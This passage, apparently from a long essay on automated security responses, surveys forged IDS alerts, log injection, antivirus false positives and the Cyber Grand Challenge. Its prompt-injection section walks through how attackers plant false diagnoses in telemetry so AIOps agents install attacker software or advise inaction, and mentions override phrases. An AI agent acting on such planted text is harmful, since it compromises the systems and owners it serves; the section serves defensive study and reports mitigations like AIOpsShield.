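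TCP traffic, which includes most web traffic, is harder to forge. Each TCP connection opens with a three-message handshake. The second message goes to the claimed source address, so a forger elsewhere doesn't see it and normally can't complete the handshake. An IDS that waits for the handshake is therefore harder to trigger with forged traffic. Ptacek and Newsham tested four commercial products by sending the text of a known attack as if over an open connection, when none existed. Two of them, RealSecure and NFR, reported an attack.

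Those products are long gone, but Ptacek and Newsham's conclusion doesn't depend on them. Some kinds of attack may never justify an automatic countermeasure, because anyone can carry them out from a false address without needing to see the replies. Others justify one only if the IDS interprets network traffic very reliably.

### Four precautions and their costs

*Active Response* (2004), a chapter in a handbook on the free IDS Snort, gives the risk of self-imposed denial of service as a main reason many companies hesitated to automate their responses. Much of the chapter covers SnortSam, a program that takes alerts from Snort and has a firewall block the source of the traffic that triggered them. SnortSam and similar tools offer several precautions.

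The simplest safeguard is a list of addresses that the software must never block. The chapter suggests including the site's own servers and the router that connects the site to its provider, and it advises caution about any product without such a list. The drawback is that the software will let through attacks from listed addresses, for example if someone breaks into a partner's network that is on the list. The administrator also has to think of every address that matters, which is the problem Toth had with dependencies.

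Blocks can also expire. An attempted break-in usually takes seconds or minutes, so the chapter argues that a block needn't last much longer, and a short one does less harm if it was a mistake. But a real attacker can wait for it to end, and a forger can renew it. If blocks last ten minutes, a forger can keep the victim out all day with 144 forged attacks, one every ten minutes. The expiry times in ADEPTS have a similar weakness, because signs of a continuing attack keep a response in force, and a forger can supply those signs.

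A third precaution is to respond only to attacks over connections that are hard to forge. The chapter's two examples differ in this respect, though the text doesn't point it out. The first is a request for a web forum's password file, and its Snort rule applies only within an established TCP connection. The second is an attack on a file server over UDP, which has no handshake, and its rule looks only for certain bytes in a packet. Both examples were chosen because they cause few false positives, and SnortSam blocks the source in either case. That is a reasonable way to avoid accidental blocks, but one UDP packet with the right bytes and a forged source address should be enough to trigger the second block.

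Leaving UDP attacks alone is also risky. The Slammer worm of 2003 fitted into a single 404-byte UDP packet. According to the chapter, blocking its source would have come too late, and only a device in the path of the traffic could have stopped it, by discarding the packet. A forger can also do much less harm by triggering such a device, because it can discard one packet and let through everything else from that address. However, according to the chapter, a device in this position does more damage if it is compromised.

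Finally, the software can limit the number of blocks. According to a comment in SnortSam's source code (in a copy kept by CESNET, the Czech academic network), if the program receives too many block requests within a set interval, it removes the most recent blocks and waits for the attack to end. This stops a forger from shutting out hundreds of customers, but it also lets the forger switch the response off. Having no limit is hardly better. Ptacek and Newsham note that a router can hold only so many filters, so an attacker can fill it with reactions to fake attacks and leave no room for a reaction to the real one.

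### From forged addresses to forged text

In the DNS example, the attacker forges a packet's source address. *Remote log injection on DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts* (Cid, 2007) showed that an attacker can get the same result over a genuine connection. These three programs monitored a server's login records and blocked addresses with too many failed attempts.

*Log injection*, Cid's accompanying article, explains the flaw. When a login fails, the server logs a line with the caller's address and some text the caller supplied, such as a user name. The programs searched these lines for phrases that indicate a failure and took the address that followed. A caller could therefore get somebody else's address blocked by supplying text that contained such a phrase and that address. Under the default settings of DenyHosts, which had more than 6,000 users according to its website, five such attempts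 were enough. The caller could also replace the address with a word that stands for every address, which made the server refuse logins from everyone. According to Cid's announcement, this bypassed the list of addresses never to block.

A one-character change fixed DenyHosts by making it accept the phrase only at the end of a line. The makers of the other two programs had already issued patches. INCIBE's *CVE-2007-4323* (2007), an entry in a Spanish government institute's database of known flaws, distinguishes this flaw from an earlier one of the same kind in DenyHosts. Still, a conventional program reads its log with a fixed pattern, which a programmer can tighten until a stranger's text no longer matches.

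### Prompt injection

A language model has no such pattern to tighten. It receives the operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence of text, and what it does next depends on all of it. Prompt injection attacks exploit this by placing text in an agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the underlying failure to separate instructions from content "instruction boundary collapse".

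An attacker can type instructions into a model's input (direct prompt injection) or leave them where the model will read them later, such as on a web page (indirect prompt injection). Logs are especially convenient for indirect injection. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a defender's systems record hostile requests by design, so an attacker can deliver the intrusion and the instructions to the model in the same request.

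*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of such attacks on agents that repair systems. AIOps is short for AI for IT operations. When an alert arrives, an AIOps agent reads the system's telemetry (logs, measurements and records of how requests passed through the system), works out a cause, and proposes a fix or carries it out.

The attacker in the study is an outsider with no account on the system and no knowledge of the agent. Earlier researchers had steered trained network defenders through false telemetry, but their attackers already controlled part of the network. The attack of Pasquini and colleagues goes as follows:

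1. The attacker learns from the public side of the site what software it runs.
2. The attacker writes a short text that gives a plausible but false cause for a fault and recommends a fix. The fix would make the system insecure.
3. An automatic tool sends the site many faulty requests containing this text. Applications tend to record errors together with the input that led to them, so some of the text ends up in the telemetry. On one test application, 120 requests left 29 such entries.
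4. The burst of errors sets off an alert, which starts the agent.
5. The agent looks for the cause of the errors, finds the attacker's explanation and adopts the attacker's fix.

Pasquini and colleagues tried this on three test applications, with two agent designs and two language models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1). They tested three harmful fixes: installing software from a source the attacker controls, going back to a version with a known flaw, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agent produced the attacker's fix in 90% of the 180 trials. A separate language model judged whether the agent's fix matched the attacker's, and a manual check of 20 trials found no misjudgements.

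The success rate varied with how much the attacker could write. It was 97% on the easiest application and 82% on the hardest, where the attacker's text reached the telemetry only as part of web addresses and arrived garbled. The attack succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% against GPT-4.1. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, which may resist the attack better still, but two models are thin evidence for a trend. The attack also worked in 11 of 15 trials against an agent that ran on a schedule, without any alert.

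Pasquini and colleagues tried ten standard prompt-injection phrases, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, on the combination they considered easiest to attack. None worked, and in about half the trials the agent recognised the text as malicious. Their own text reads like the diagnosis the agent is looking for and contains no orders. They call this technique adversarial reward-hacking, after the tendency of AI systems to take shortcuts that satisfy the literal wording of a goal. Detectors built for prompt injection mostly missed these texts. Two caught none, and a third caught 15%.

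### What the attacker gains

In both the DNS example and Pasquini's experiments, the attacker supplies the evidence on which the defender acts. The attacker can now also use that evidence to suggest what the defender should do. Someone who forged an attack in 1998 could trigger only a response that the site had already chosen, and the worst result was usually an outage. An agent with command-line access can do almost anything an administrator can, so forged telemetry can lead it to install the attacker's software and let the attacker into the system.

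The older precautions work poorly here. Checking the connection doesn't help, because the attacker's requests come over real connections. Limiting the number of actions doesn't help if the attacker needs only one, and undoing the installation an hour later won't remove an intruder who has used that hour to set up other access.

Requiring a person's approval does help, since the 90% counts fixes that agents produced, not systems that attackers took over. But Pasquini and colleagues noticed that the agents' false diagnoses often included true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. A reviewer who sees a recommendation that fits the system may well approve it.

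An attacker can also prevent a response by adding text to the logs. Pandey and Bhujang tested this with a small model, GPT-4o mini, which could give advice but not act. They generated artificial logs of attacks, added four kinds of text to them, and had the model label each event, summarise it or recommend a response. They counted the added text as successful if the model called the event harmless, left out or played down the attack, or advised against acting. The table gives the average success rate over the four kinds of text.

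| Defence | Labelling | Summarising | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted data | 8% | 31% | 13% |
| The same, plus a filter for suspicious words | 11% | 19% | 9% |
| Fields marked, and a fixed set of possible answers | 12% | 16% | 8% |

The averages hide large differences. Direct orders never changed a label, but text claiming to come from a security administrator led the model to label 68% of attacks harmless when there was no defence. The last row matters most for agents that can act. The model could choose only among three prepared recommendations, yet a false claim of authority still led it to advise doing nothing about 20% of the attacks. A closed action list, which fixes the permitted actions and checks their arguments, would prevent an agent from installing the attacker's software, but it can't ensure that the agent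 chooses the right action. Pandey and Bhujang would let a model recommend inaction only if software can check the evidence for it. They tested one model on artificial logs, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

### Removing the attacker's words

Later papers assume the danger is real. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to, and *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tests a filter that screens log text before a model reads it.

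Pasquini and colleagues propose removing the attacker's text before the agent sees it. Before the agent goes into service, their tool, AIOpsShield, sends the application the same kinds of faulty requests as the attack, but with a harmless marker in place of the attacker's text. An outsider can write to any part of the telemetry where the marker appears. The tool builds a template for each entry containing the marker, and once the agent is in service, it replaces the outsider's part of those entries with a neutral label, such as "User#12". The same input always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused 50 errors. Human operators can still read the original text.

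AIOpsShield stopped all of the earlier attacks. The agent did its normal work about as well as before, solving 17 of 36 benchmark runs compared with 18 without the tool. However, the test didn't include attacks redesigned to get around the defence. AIOpsShield protects only the entries found during its preparation, needs telemetry with a regular structure, and doesn't cover other routes to the agent, such as a malicious tool.

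The defence also assumes that what users typed is seldom needed to find a fault, which suits repair better than security. Pasquini and colleagues argue for this assumption, and their benchmark supports it, with faults such as wrong port numbers and missing database users. In an intrusion, however, what the attacker typed is often the main evidence. An attack on a database may consist entirely of text entered in a search box, and an agent that sees only a neutral label can't recognise it. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI systems that investigate security incidents, but their defence would be harder to use there.

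*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes an agent that investigates intrusions into cloud storage. The design keeps the attacker's text but separates what the cloud provider recorded, such as the time of a request, from what the client supplied, such as a file name. Client text should reach the model only in a shortened and clearly marked form, and the software that links events should never use it raw. The prototype follows this rule only in part, by linking events solely through the provider's fields. Pandey and Bhujang also marked the text, and attacks still produced harmful recommendations 13% of the time. The two comparable incident-response agents examined in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* have less protection, since neither treats telemetry as untrusted.

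## Welchia, McAfee and Defender: automatic repairs that disabled working machines

An automatic response can do damage even when no attacker has forged an alert or planned the harm. In August 2003, Welchia, a worm that repaired computers, clogged the networks it travelled through. In April 2010, McAfee's antivirus program removed a file that Windows needs to run, and in January 2023, Microsoft Defender deleted the shortcuts people use to open their programs.

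### Welchia, August 2003

The Blaster worm, which Chari and colleagues later used as their example, began spreading on 11 August 2003. It exploited a flaw in RPC, the part of Windows that lets one machine ask another to run a task. Microsoft had published a patch nearly four weeks earlier, but many machines still lacked it. On 18 August a second worm appeared, known as Welchia or Nachi, whose author apparently wanted to help. Bekker (2003), in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, and ITBusiness.ca's *Fear of a white hat* describe roughly this sequence:

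1. Welchia entered a machine through the flaw that Blaster used, or through an older flaw in Microsoft's web server.
2. If Blaster was there, Welchia removed it.
3. It downloaded Microsoft's patch and installed it.
4. It searched the network for more machines to enter.

The worm would delete itself once the machine's clock reached 2004.

Any machine that Welchia entered through Blaster's flaw lacked the patch, so the damage came from the repair rather than from a false positive. Welchia could crash the RPC service on Windows 2000 machines, and it left a small file-transfer server on every machine it entered, which made them less secure. But the search for new machines did the most harm. Neel Mehta, a researcher at Internet Security Systems, told ITBusiness.ca that Welchia searched over 300 connections at once, compared with Blaster's 20. At that rate, a thousand infected machines could try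 300,000 addresses at once.

The best-documented victim was the Navy–Marine Corps Intranet, which the contractor EDS ran for the US Navy. According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl*, the worm infected thousands of machines, brought web access on 50,000 PCs almost to a standstill, and clogged email and some shared drives. Most of the affected users may therefore have had uninfected computers on a saturated network. A researcher passed on a news article that put the unusable share of the network at three quarters. That doesn't fit well with the first figure, because the network had 96,815 users at the time, so 50,000 PCs would be about half of it if each user had one. The two figures may also measure different things, since a PC with very slow web access is not necessarily unusable.

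The Navy's antivirus software recognised Blaster, the worm Welchia was written to remove, and had kept it out. But Symantec, which supplied the software, had no signature for Welchia until the Monday night. By Wednesday morning the Navy and its contractors had contained Welchia without shutting the network down.

The patch would have kept Welchia out too, and the Navy had been testing it for a month. Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the network, said the Navy tested each patch thoroughly before installing it widely because earlier ones had caused problems. He said of this caution, "Usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you." The Navy was about to install the patch that week, and he wished it had done so two days earlier. Aliant Telecom, a Canadian company that Welchia also reached, avoided large-scale disruption partly because it had been patching since Blaster.

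On Tuesday 19 August the worm hit Air Canada's call centre in Toronto and its check-in systems across the country, according to Associated Press' *Computer virus hinders Air Canada operations*, and staff had to check passengers in by hand. Its flight operations systems kept working, according to The Irish Times' *Virus cripples Air Canada check-in counters*. In Kentucky, the worm interfered with state computers for vehicle registration, food stamps and child support, according to CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*.

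Naraine (2003), in *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*, reported that a month later the worm temporarily crippled the system the US State Department used to screen visa applicants. The department cut communications between its domestic and overseas offices while it cleaned the network, a containment measure that was itself disruptive.

The good Welchia did is harder to measure. Symantec put the number of machines infected by either worm at 700,000 after the first few days, but that total doesn't separate the machines Welchia repaired from those it only infected.

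### The argument over defensive worms

Security researchers had been arguing about such worms for years. On the day Welchia appeared, David Meltzer of the security company Intrusec wrote to Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, that it belonged to a growing group of "good/defensive worms". His post, *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (Meltzer, 2003), lists earlier writing on both sides, including the column "Up With Good Worms" and an article against Cheese, a 2001 worm that patched Linux machines. Code Green, another defensive worm from 2001, targeted the Code Red worm.

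Three days before Welchia, Daniel Rudolph had proposed almost exactly the same thing on another list, Full Disclosure. His worm would use Blaster's own method to enter machines, remove Blaster, and then install the patch "or at least inform the user". The replies, in DuFresne (2003), *Re: msblast DDos counter measures*, were scornful. Paul Schmehl did not want to have to explain to users that some worms are bad and others good, and Ron DuFresne assumed that the author would go to jail. Rudolph's milder option, only telling the user about the patch, resembles a passive response. But the worm would still have had to search for machines in the same way, so it could have produced the same traffic.

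Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at Berkeley, answered Meltzer within hours. In Weaver (2003), *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, he called defensive worms blatantly illegal and argued that they would not work against a competent attacker anyway. First, by the time somebody has written, tested and released the repair worm, the attacking worm has spread everywhere and had its chance to do damage. If defenders could act earlier than that, they could use ordinary automatic updates instead. Second, an attacking worm can block the route it used to get in. Slammer, for instance, kept the service it had entered so busy that nothing else could get through. Weaver thought, without being sure, that Blaster had a similar effect.

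Three days later, Weaver posted the report about the Navy and called it "the final nail in the coffin" for the idea. That seems a little hasty, because Welchia searched for machines much more aggressively than Blaster, and a repair worm with a limit on its connections would have put less load on the Navy's network. But the limit would also have slowed the worm's spread, worsening a problem Weaver had already pointed out, that repair worms arrive late.

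Another objection would hold even for a perfectly tuned worm. John Aycock, a computer scientist at the University of Calgary who saw some appeal in the idea, told ITBusiness.ca that network users had not subscribed to a bug-fixing service or given informed consent to let an outsider in. Consent matters practically as well as legally, since the Navy was still finding out whether the patch would break anything on its machines when Welchia installed it. The Navy never chose this repair, so the damage wasn't strictly self-inflicted, as it was in the later cases, where customers had installed the software and allowed it to act.

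### McAfee's update 5958, April 2010

The Navy tested patches for weeks, but organisations have long rushed to install antivirus updates. Vendors release new detection rules almost every day, and a rule installed after an attack is too late to prevent it.

McAfee released update 5958 at 6 a.m. Pacific time on 21 April 2010, according to a company statement printed by Krebs on Security (2010). The update contained a new rule for W32/Wecorl.a, malware that attacks Windows system files. On machines running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the rule also matched svchost.exe, an uninfected file that many Windows services need in order to run. McAfee's software treated the file as infected and tried to clean, quarantine or delete it. Many machines then restarted repeatedly. According to Microsoft, a machine that had lost the file might also shut down, crash, or keep running without a network connection.

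The alert alone would have been only a nuisance. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) links the loss of service to the software's attempt to clean the file. The software's static mapping from detection to response did not distinguish a stray download from a file that the whole machine depends on. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* notes that machines failed whether the file was quarantined or gone, even though quarantine usually seems a cautious choice because it keeps the file.

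McAfee's explanation changed over the first two days. The company at first described "moderate to significant performance issues", and a spokesman told eWeek that the update had passed its quality testing. Barry McPherson, the head of technical support, later said that a recent change to the test environment had let the faulty file through (AFP, *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls*, 2010).

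A McAfee engineer later gave more detail at a meeting of angry customers, one of whom wrote up the talk in 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010). Someone had rebuilt the test environment to match a government defence customer's systems and nobody had restored the standard one, so the tests did not show the conflict with Service Pack 3. This is one customer's account, but it fits McPherson's statement.

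Nobody outside the company knows how many machines failed. McAfee estimated that the fault had affected less than 0.5 per cent of its business customers and a smaller share of consumers, but declined to say how many machines were involved. IEEE Spectrum mentions guesses as high as 300,000, which is 0.5 per cent of the 60 million business users McAfee claimed. Whoever made that guess may have applied the company's percentage to the wrong total, because the percentage refers to customers, and a single customer can have thousands of machines.

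One such customer was the University of Michigan, where nearly a third of the computers in the health system and medical school went down at around 11 a.m., according to Reed (2010), in *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System*. Infopackets' *McAfee Update Crashes 'Hundreds of Thousands' XP PCs* puts the number at 8,000 out of 25,000. The University of Calgary reported 1,500 to 2,000 affected computers, according to the Red Deer Advocate's *McAfee software goes berserk*. About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating emergency patients who had no serious injury and postponed some operations, according to CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem*. Kentucky's state police had to switch off the computers in their patrol cars.

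Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) reported that the fault apparently affected only machines with a certain scanning option switched on, which was off by default. If that is right, the fault disabled only the machines of customers who had chosen more thorough protection.

McAfee removed the update from its corporate download servers within five hours and issued a corrected one the same day, followed by a repair tool that Thursday. But machines that kept restarting or had no network connection couldn't download either, so technicians had to go from one computer to the next. The head of a computer forensics firm estimated that each would take half an hour, which at Michigan would come to 4,000 hours. McAfee offered to reimburse home users' reasonable repair costs and told investors to expect a loss of at least one or two cents per share, according to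 CRN's *McAfee Q1 Profits Decrease On Delayed Deals, Botched Antivirus Update*.

The company's engineer also admitted that McAfee had no quick way to recall an update, because it copied each file to many servers and could not withdraw it from one central place. McAfee planned two more rounds of testing before each release, and a list of critical system files that its software should leave alone. The list is the same precaution as SnortSam's list of addresses never to block, and it can fail in a similar way. In April 2026, *Datto AV* (2026), a notice on Kaseya's status page, described an antivirus component that sometimes became active during startup, before the customer's settings had fully loaded. For that short time it could quarantine files that the settings allowed.

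### Microsoft Defender's missing shortcuts, January 2023

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, security software for organisations, has optional rules against behaviour common in attacks. One rule stops macros, small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions. On 13 January 2023, after an update, the rule began to match harmless files, and Microsoft Defender deleted them. Most were shortcuts, the small files behind the icons in the Start menu and the taskbar. *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) gives Microsoft's account.

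Only customers who had the rule in "block" mode and had received one of four faulty updates lost anything. In "audit" mode, the rule was equally wrong but only wrote an entry in a log, so customers who had chosen this passive response kept their shortcuts. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender update kills Start Menu shortcuts and program files on Windows* reported that Microsoft recommended switching to audit mode as a stopgap.

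The harm was milder than in 2010, because machines kept running and most people could presumably still find their programs with some effort. Microsoft did not publish a count of affected machines. Woodgate's post includes a search that administrators could run on their own records. One version only shows whether the total is above 10,000, so Microsoft evidently thought some customers might have that many.

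Microsoft released a corrected update within a day, but it did not restore anything that Defender had deleted, and repairing the damage took much longer. Microsoft then published a script that recreated the shortcuts for 33 popular programs, and administrators could add others by editing a list. Some users had trouble with the script and wrote their own, according to ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update*. By 23 January, the script had reached version 5.0, which could recover files from the copies that Windows sometimes keeps of a disk's earlier state, and a companion program restored the taskbar icons. Microsoft still claimed to recreate Start menu links only for "a significant sub-set of the affected applications".

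Where such copies existed, version 5.0 could perform a true rollback. The first version only made new shortcuts from a list of 33 that people were likely to have had. Shortcuts are easy to guess because they only have to point to programs that are still there. This method would not have recovered documents if the rule had deleted those instead.

### Root certificates, spring 2026

Faults of this kind still happen. In November 2025, Microsoft Defender raised false alarms about svchost.exe, the same file as in the McAfee case, and about PowerShell, a Windows tool for administrators. The results were mild this time. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) mentions repeated notifications and webcams that may have stopped working.

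A more serious fault followed a few months later, after an attack on DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates. These let a computer check who made a program or runs a website. The attackers tricked DigiCert's support staff into opening malware, obtained codes for certificates that other companies had ordered, and used some of the certificates to make malicious programs look trustworthy. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, and Microsoft added a rule to Defender to protect customers from the stolen ones.

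The rule was too broad and also matched two DigiCert root certificates that had no part in the theft. Windows relies on these certificates to decide whether to trust many others. Microsoft Defender labelled the two root certificates a Trojan and removed them. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, dates the faulty update to 30 April, while Airlock Digital's *When Certificate Trust Fails* dates it to 3 May. Microsoft's corrected update restored the certificates, according to iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups*. Microsoft could do this because it knew which two certificates were missing and the affected machines could still receive updates.

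Underhill reports that some organisations added to the damage by mistaking the alerts for a real infection and rebuilding whole systems. Restoring two certificates would have been enough. These operators believed a false alarm and responded far more drastically than the software had, whereas Axelsson worried about operators who stop believing alarms.

In the same month, Windows updates caused damage while addressing a real danger. The updates, from 14 April, blocked a driver (a program that runs with the highest privileges) because it had a flaw that researchers had rated 9.3 out of 10. Several backup products relied on that driver, and iTnews reported that they could no longer open their backup images properly and that attempts to restore from them could time out. This left companies with less reliable backups if another repair went wrong. Better detection would not have helped, because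 the missing information was that the backup products depended on the driver. An administrator has to enter this sort of dependency in Toth's model.

### One error on every machine at once

The cost models described earlier in effect evaluate one mistake at a time. In these cases, a single mistake in a rule was repeated on thousands of machines. In a hypothetical company with 10,000 computers, antivirus software wrongly disables one computer a day on average. If the errors are scattered, a technician spends half an hour a day on repairs. Suppose instead that the software gets one new rule a day, and that one rule in 10,000 disables every computer. The average is still one computer a day, but the company has no trouble for about 27 years and then loses all 10,000 in a morning. The repairs take 5,000 hours, so twenty technicians would need more than six weeks.

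A calculation based on averages gives both situations the same damage estimate. It also leaves out the loss of substitutes. In Toth's example, customers could use either of two web servers, so blocking one did them no harm. If both servers run the same antivirus software, one bad rule can disable both. Similarly, a hospital ward that would normally borrow a computer from the ward next door can't do so if the same rule has disabled that computer too.

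Real faults are more frequent than one in 10,000 updates. The customer who wrote for 404 Tech Support estimated that McAfee had made such an error once in about four years. With nearly daily releases, that is roughly one update in 1,400. IEEE Spectrum mentioned a similar McAfee fault from 2008, which would double the rate.

In the CrowdStrike crash of July 2024, a faulty detection update crashed the machines directly, and the software took no response action. The crash resembles the McAfee case only in that the fault spread to many machines at once. SC Media reported a fault similar to CrowdStrike's but far milder in 2026, when a bug made Microsoft Defender's own scans fail.

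Releasing an update in stages limits how many machines one error can reach. In 2010 this happened partly by luck, because offices on the US West Coast had not yet opened and many organisations there escaped. Customers can also stage updates themselves. 404 Tech Support first suggests delaying every update until others have tried it, but raises the question of what happens if everybody delays. A better suggestion is to install each update on a small, varied group of machines first. Customers had asked McAfee for a feature that would do this and then release the update to the rest after perhaps four hours. Michigan's computers failed about two hours after the release, so a four-hour delay would have given staff there roughly two more hours to stop the update.

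The delay does harm when the update is urgent. In August 2003, the Navy's contractor began installing the signature for Welchia within minutes of receiving it, on the same network where the Windows patch had spent a month in testing. Holding the signature back for four hours would have given the worm that much longer on an already saturated network.

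## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge: programs that patched themselves under attack

Nobody knows how much damage Welchia's repairs prevented, so it is hard to judge whether they justified clogging networks. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas in August 2016, measured protection and disruption on the same scale. Seven autonomous systems attacked and defended software for most of a day, with an air gap to keep their makers from helping. The top three prizes were $2 million, $1 million and $750,000.

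DARPA gave every system the same programs, which were small network services written for the contest with flaws built in. It used 82 of them over 96 rounds, usually 15 at a time, and each round lasted at least five minutes. Each system ran its own copies of the programs. It could attack the other six systems' copies and replace its own with patched versions.

### What a patch cost

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they helped to design. For each program in each round,

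score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

*Availability* runs from 0 to 1 and is the lower of two scores. One reflects how many test interactions the program still handles correctly. The other falls as the program uses extra memory and time, but the first 5% of extra use does not lower it.

*Security* is 2 if no rival attacked the program successfully in that round, and 1 if any did.

*Evaluation* is 1, plus one sixth for each of the six rivals whose copy the system attacked successfully.

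Because the factors were multiplied, a program with no availability scored nothing, however secure it was. Without this rule, a system could have earned points by fielding programs that did nothing, which are perfectly secure. Installing a patch also set availability to 0 for one round, because the organisers wanted to imitate a world in which downtime is expensive. During that round, rivals could download the patch and look for weaknesses in it.

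The table shows one program in one round, for a system that attacks nobody. The two flawed patches are invented examples.

| State of the program | Availability | Security | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no successful attack | 1 | 2 | 200 |
| Original, a rival breaks in | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Offline while the patch goes in | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Patched, works as before | 1 | 2 | 200 |
| Patched, somewhat slower | 0.8 | 2 | 160 |
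| Patched, partly broken | 0.4 | 2 | 80 |

The partly broken patch scores less than the original does with a rival inside it.

Whether to patch also depends on how long the program will stay in the contest. With ten rounds left, an unpatched program will score 2,000 if nobody breaks in and 1,000 if somebody does in every round. With a perfect patch, it will score 0 in the first round and 200 in each of the other nine, for a total of 1,800. If q is the probability that rivals will attack successfully, patching gives the higher expected score when 1,800 is more than 2,000 − 1,000q, or when q is above 20%. If the patch lowers availability to 0.9, q must be above 38%. This is the expected-cost rule from the discussion of the Toth–Kruegel model, with penalties set by the organisers.

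A system that waits for an attack before patching a program loses only 100 points while the patch goes in, and gains 100 in every later round in which the attack would have continued. Rivals exploited only 20 of the 82 programs, and Price and colleagues conclude that patching in response to attacks would have scored higher than patching in advance. But a system first had to notice that an attack had succeeded. The organisers reported crashes to each system, but a crash didn't necessarily mean that anyone had broken in.

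### Mechanical Phish: patch everything

Mechanical Phish, built by security researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, finished third. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) gives an unusually frank account of the team's mistakes. The team had considered waiting for signs of an attack before patching, but found them too hard to detect. Competitors had crashed about 70% of the programs in the qualifying event, so the team assumed that a similar share would be exploited in the final, which would have made patching everything sensible.

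The system therefore patched each program in its second round, or a round later if it had an attack ready to launch first. If the patch scored badly, the system restored the original program and never patched it again.

In tests on older programs, fewer than 2% of Mechanical Phish's patches had broken a program or slowed it too much. The team decided that thorough testing during the contest wasn't worth the effort, and checked only that a patched program didn't crash on a few fixed inputs. In the final, Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 programs and had to withdraw 17 of them, ten because the program no longer worked properly and seven because it was too slow. A bug also made it submit different patches for the same program in successive rounds. The team estimates that it lost about 17,000 points to downtime alone.

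The most harmful patch was one that Mechanical Phish applied in round 39. Afterward, the measured performance of all Mechanical Phish's other patched programs fell sharply. The programs shared a host, so one could slow the rest. The rule for withdrawing bad patches then removed every patch, including the good ones, and each withdrawal took another program offline. The round-by-round scores in *The Only Winning Move* (fuzyll, 2016) show that Mechanical Phish earned 3,808 points in rounds 40 to 42, when a system that did nothing would have earned 8,700.

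Rollback, usually a safeguard, multiplied the damage here because the system judged each patch by a measurement that other programs could affect.

Team Shellphish later recalculated its score under other strategies:

| Strategy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything (what it did) | 254,452 | third |
| Never patch, attack as before | 267,065 | second |
| Patch a program only after attacking it | 271,506 | first |
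| Neither patch nor attack | 255,678 | third |

The winning strategy is based on the idea that rivals can copy an attack once they have seen it, so a system should patch just after launching its own. By these figures, Mechanical Phish's attacks earned about 11,400 points and its patching lost about 12,600. The patches protected it, since rivals exploited only 12 of its programs, fewer than for any other system, but they lost more points than that protection saved.

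These recalculations assume the rivals would have behaved the same way. They also count an unpatched program as exploited in every round after anyone's first successful attack on it, which if anything overstates the harm of not patching. fuzyll counts only rounds in which some attack succeeded, and gives a system that did nothing 258,500 points, again enough for third place. That score may be too high, because some attacks that failed against patched rivals might have worked on an unpatched program.

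fuzyll's totals also show how little there was to gain. With no successful attacks, doing nothing would have scored 284,400, so attacks cost the inactive system 25,900 points. Patching all 82 programs once would have cost 16,400 in downtime. Even if the patches had blocked every attack, the gain would have been 9,500 at most, and a drop in availability of about 3.5% would have wiped it out.

### Mayhem: patch only what rivals will attack

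The winner, Mayhem, came from ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Its team captain, Alex Rebert, explains the approach to Vamosi in *The Hacker Mind Podcast*. A patch can only lose points if nobody is going to exploit the program, so Mayhem tried to predict which programs rivals would exploit. For example, if it found a flaw within seconds, rivals would probably find it too. It also used the organisers' crash reports.

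Brumley (2018) writes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that Mayhem generated its own tests for each program and used them to compare several candidate patches. If a patch added more than 5% overhead, keeping the flawed original could be better, unless someone seemed to be attacking the program. According to Team Shellphish, Mayhem patched only ten programs.

Rebert's team also expected some rivals to patch a program whenever it crashed. When Mayhem could crash a program but not break into it, it sent the crashing input anyway, so that a rival might waste a round on a patch. Like the forged alert, this tactic uses the victim's own response to do the damage. It isn't clear how often it worked.

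Partway through, Mayhem stopped submitting attacks and patches. Its last successful attack came in round 49, and its makers could not intervene across the air gap. The failure hardly affected its standing, because Mayhem had built its lead in the first half and most of its rivals were losing more points from their own patches than they gained by continuing to play. By fuzyll's figures, Mayhem scored 125,028 points from round 50 to the end, almost exactly what a system doing nothing would have earned. Only Xandra scored more in those rounds, with 126,566. The other five systems were still working but scored less than Mayhem.

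### Xandra: better patches

Xandra, built by the University of Virginia and the company GrammaTech, finished second. Nguyen-Tuong, Davidson and Hiser (2018) report in *Xandra* that the system ranked first in security, second in availability and fourth in attacks. Many of its defences were general. It rewrote a program so that each jump in the code had to land at an approved place, then optimised the program to recover some of the lost speed.

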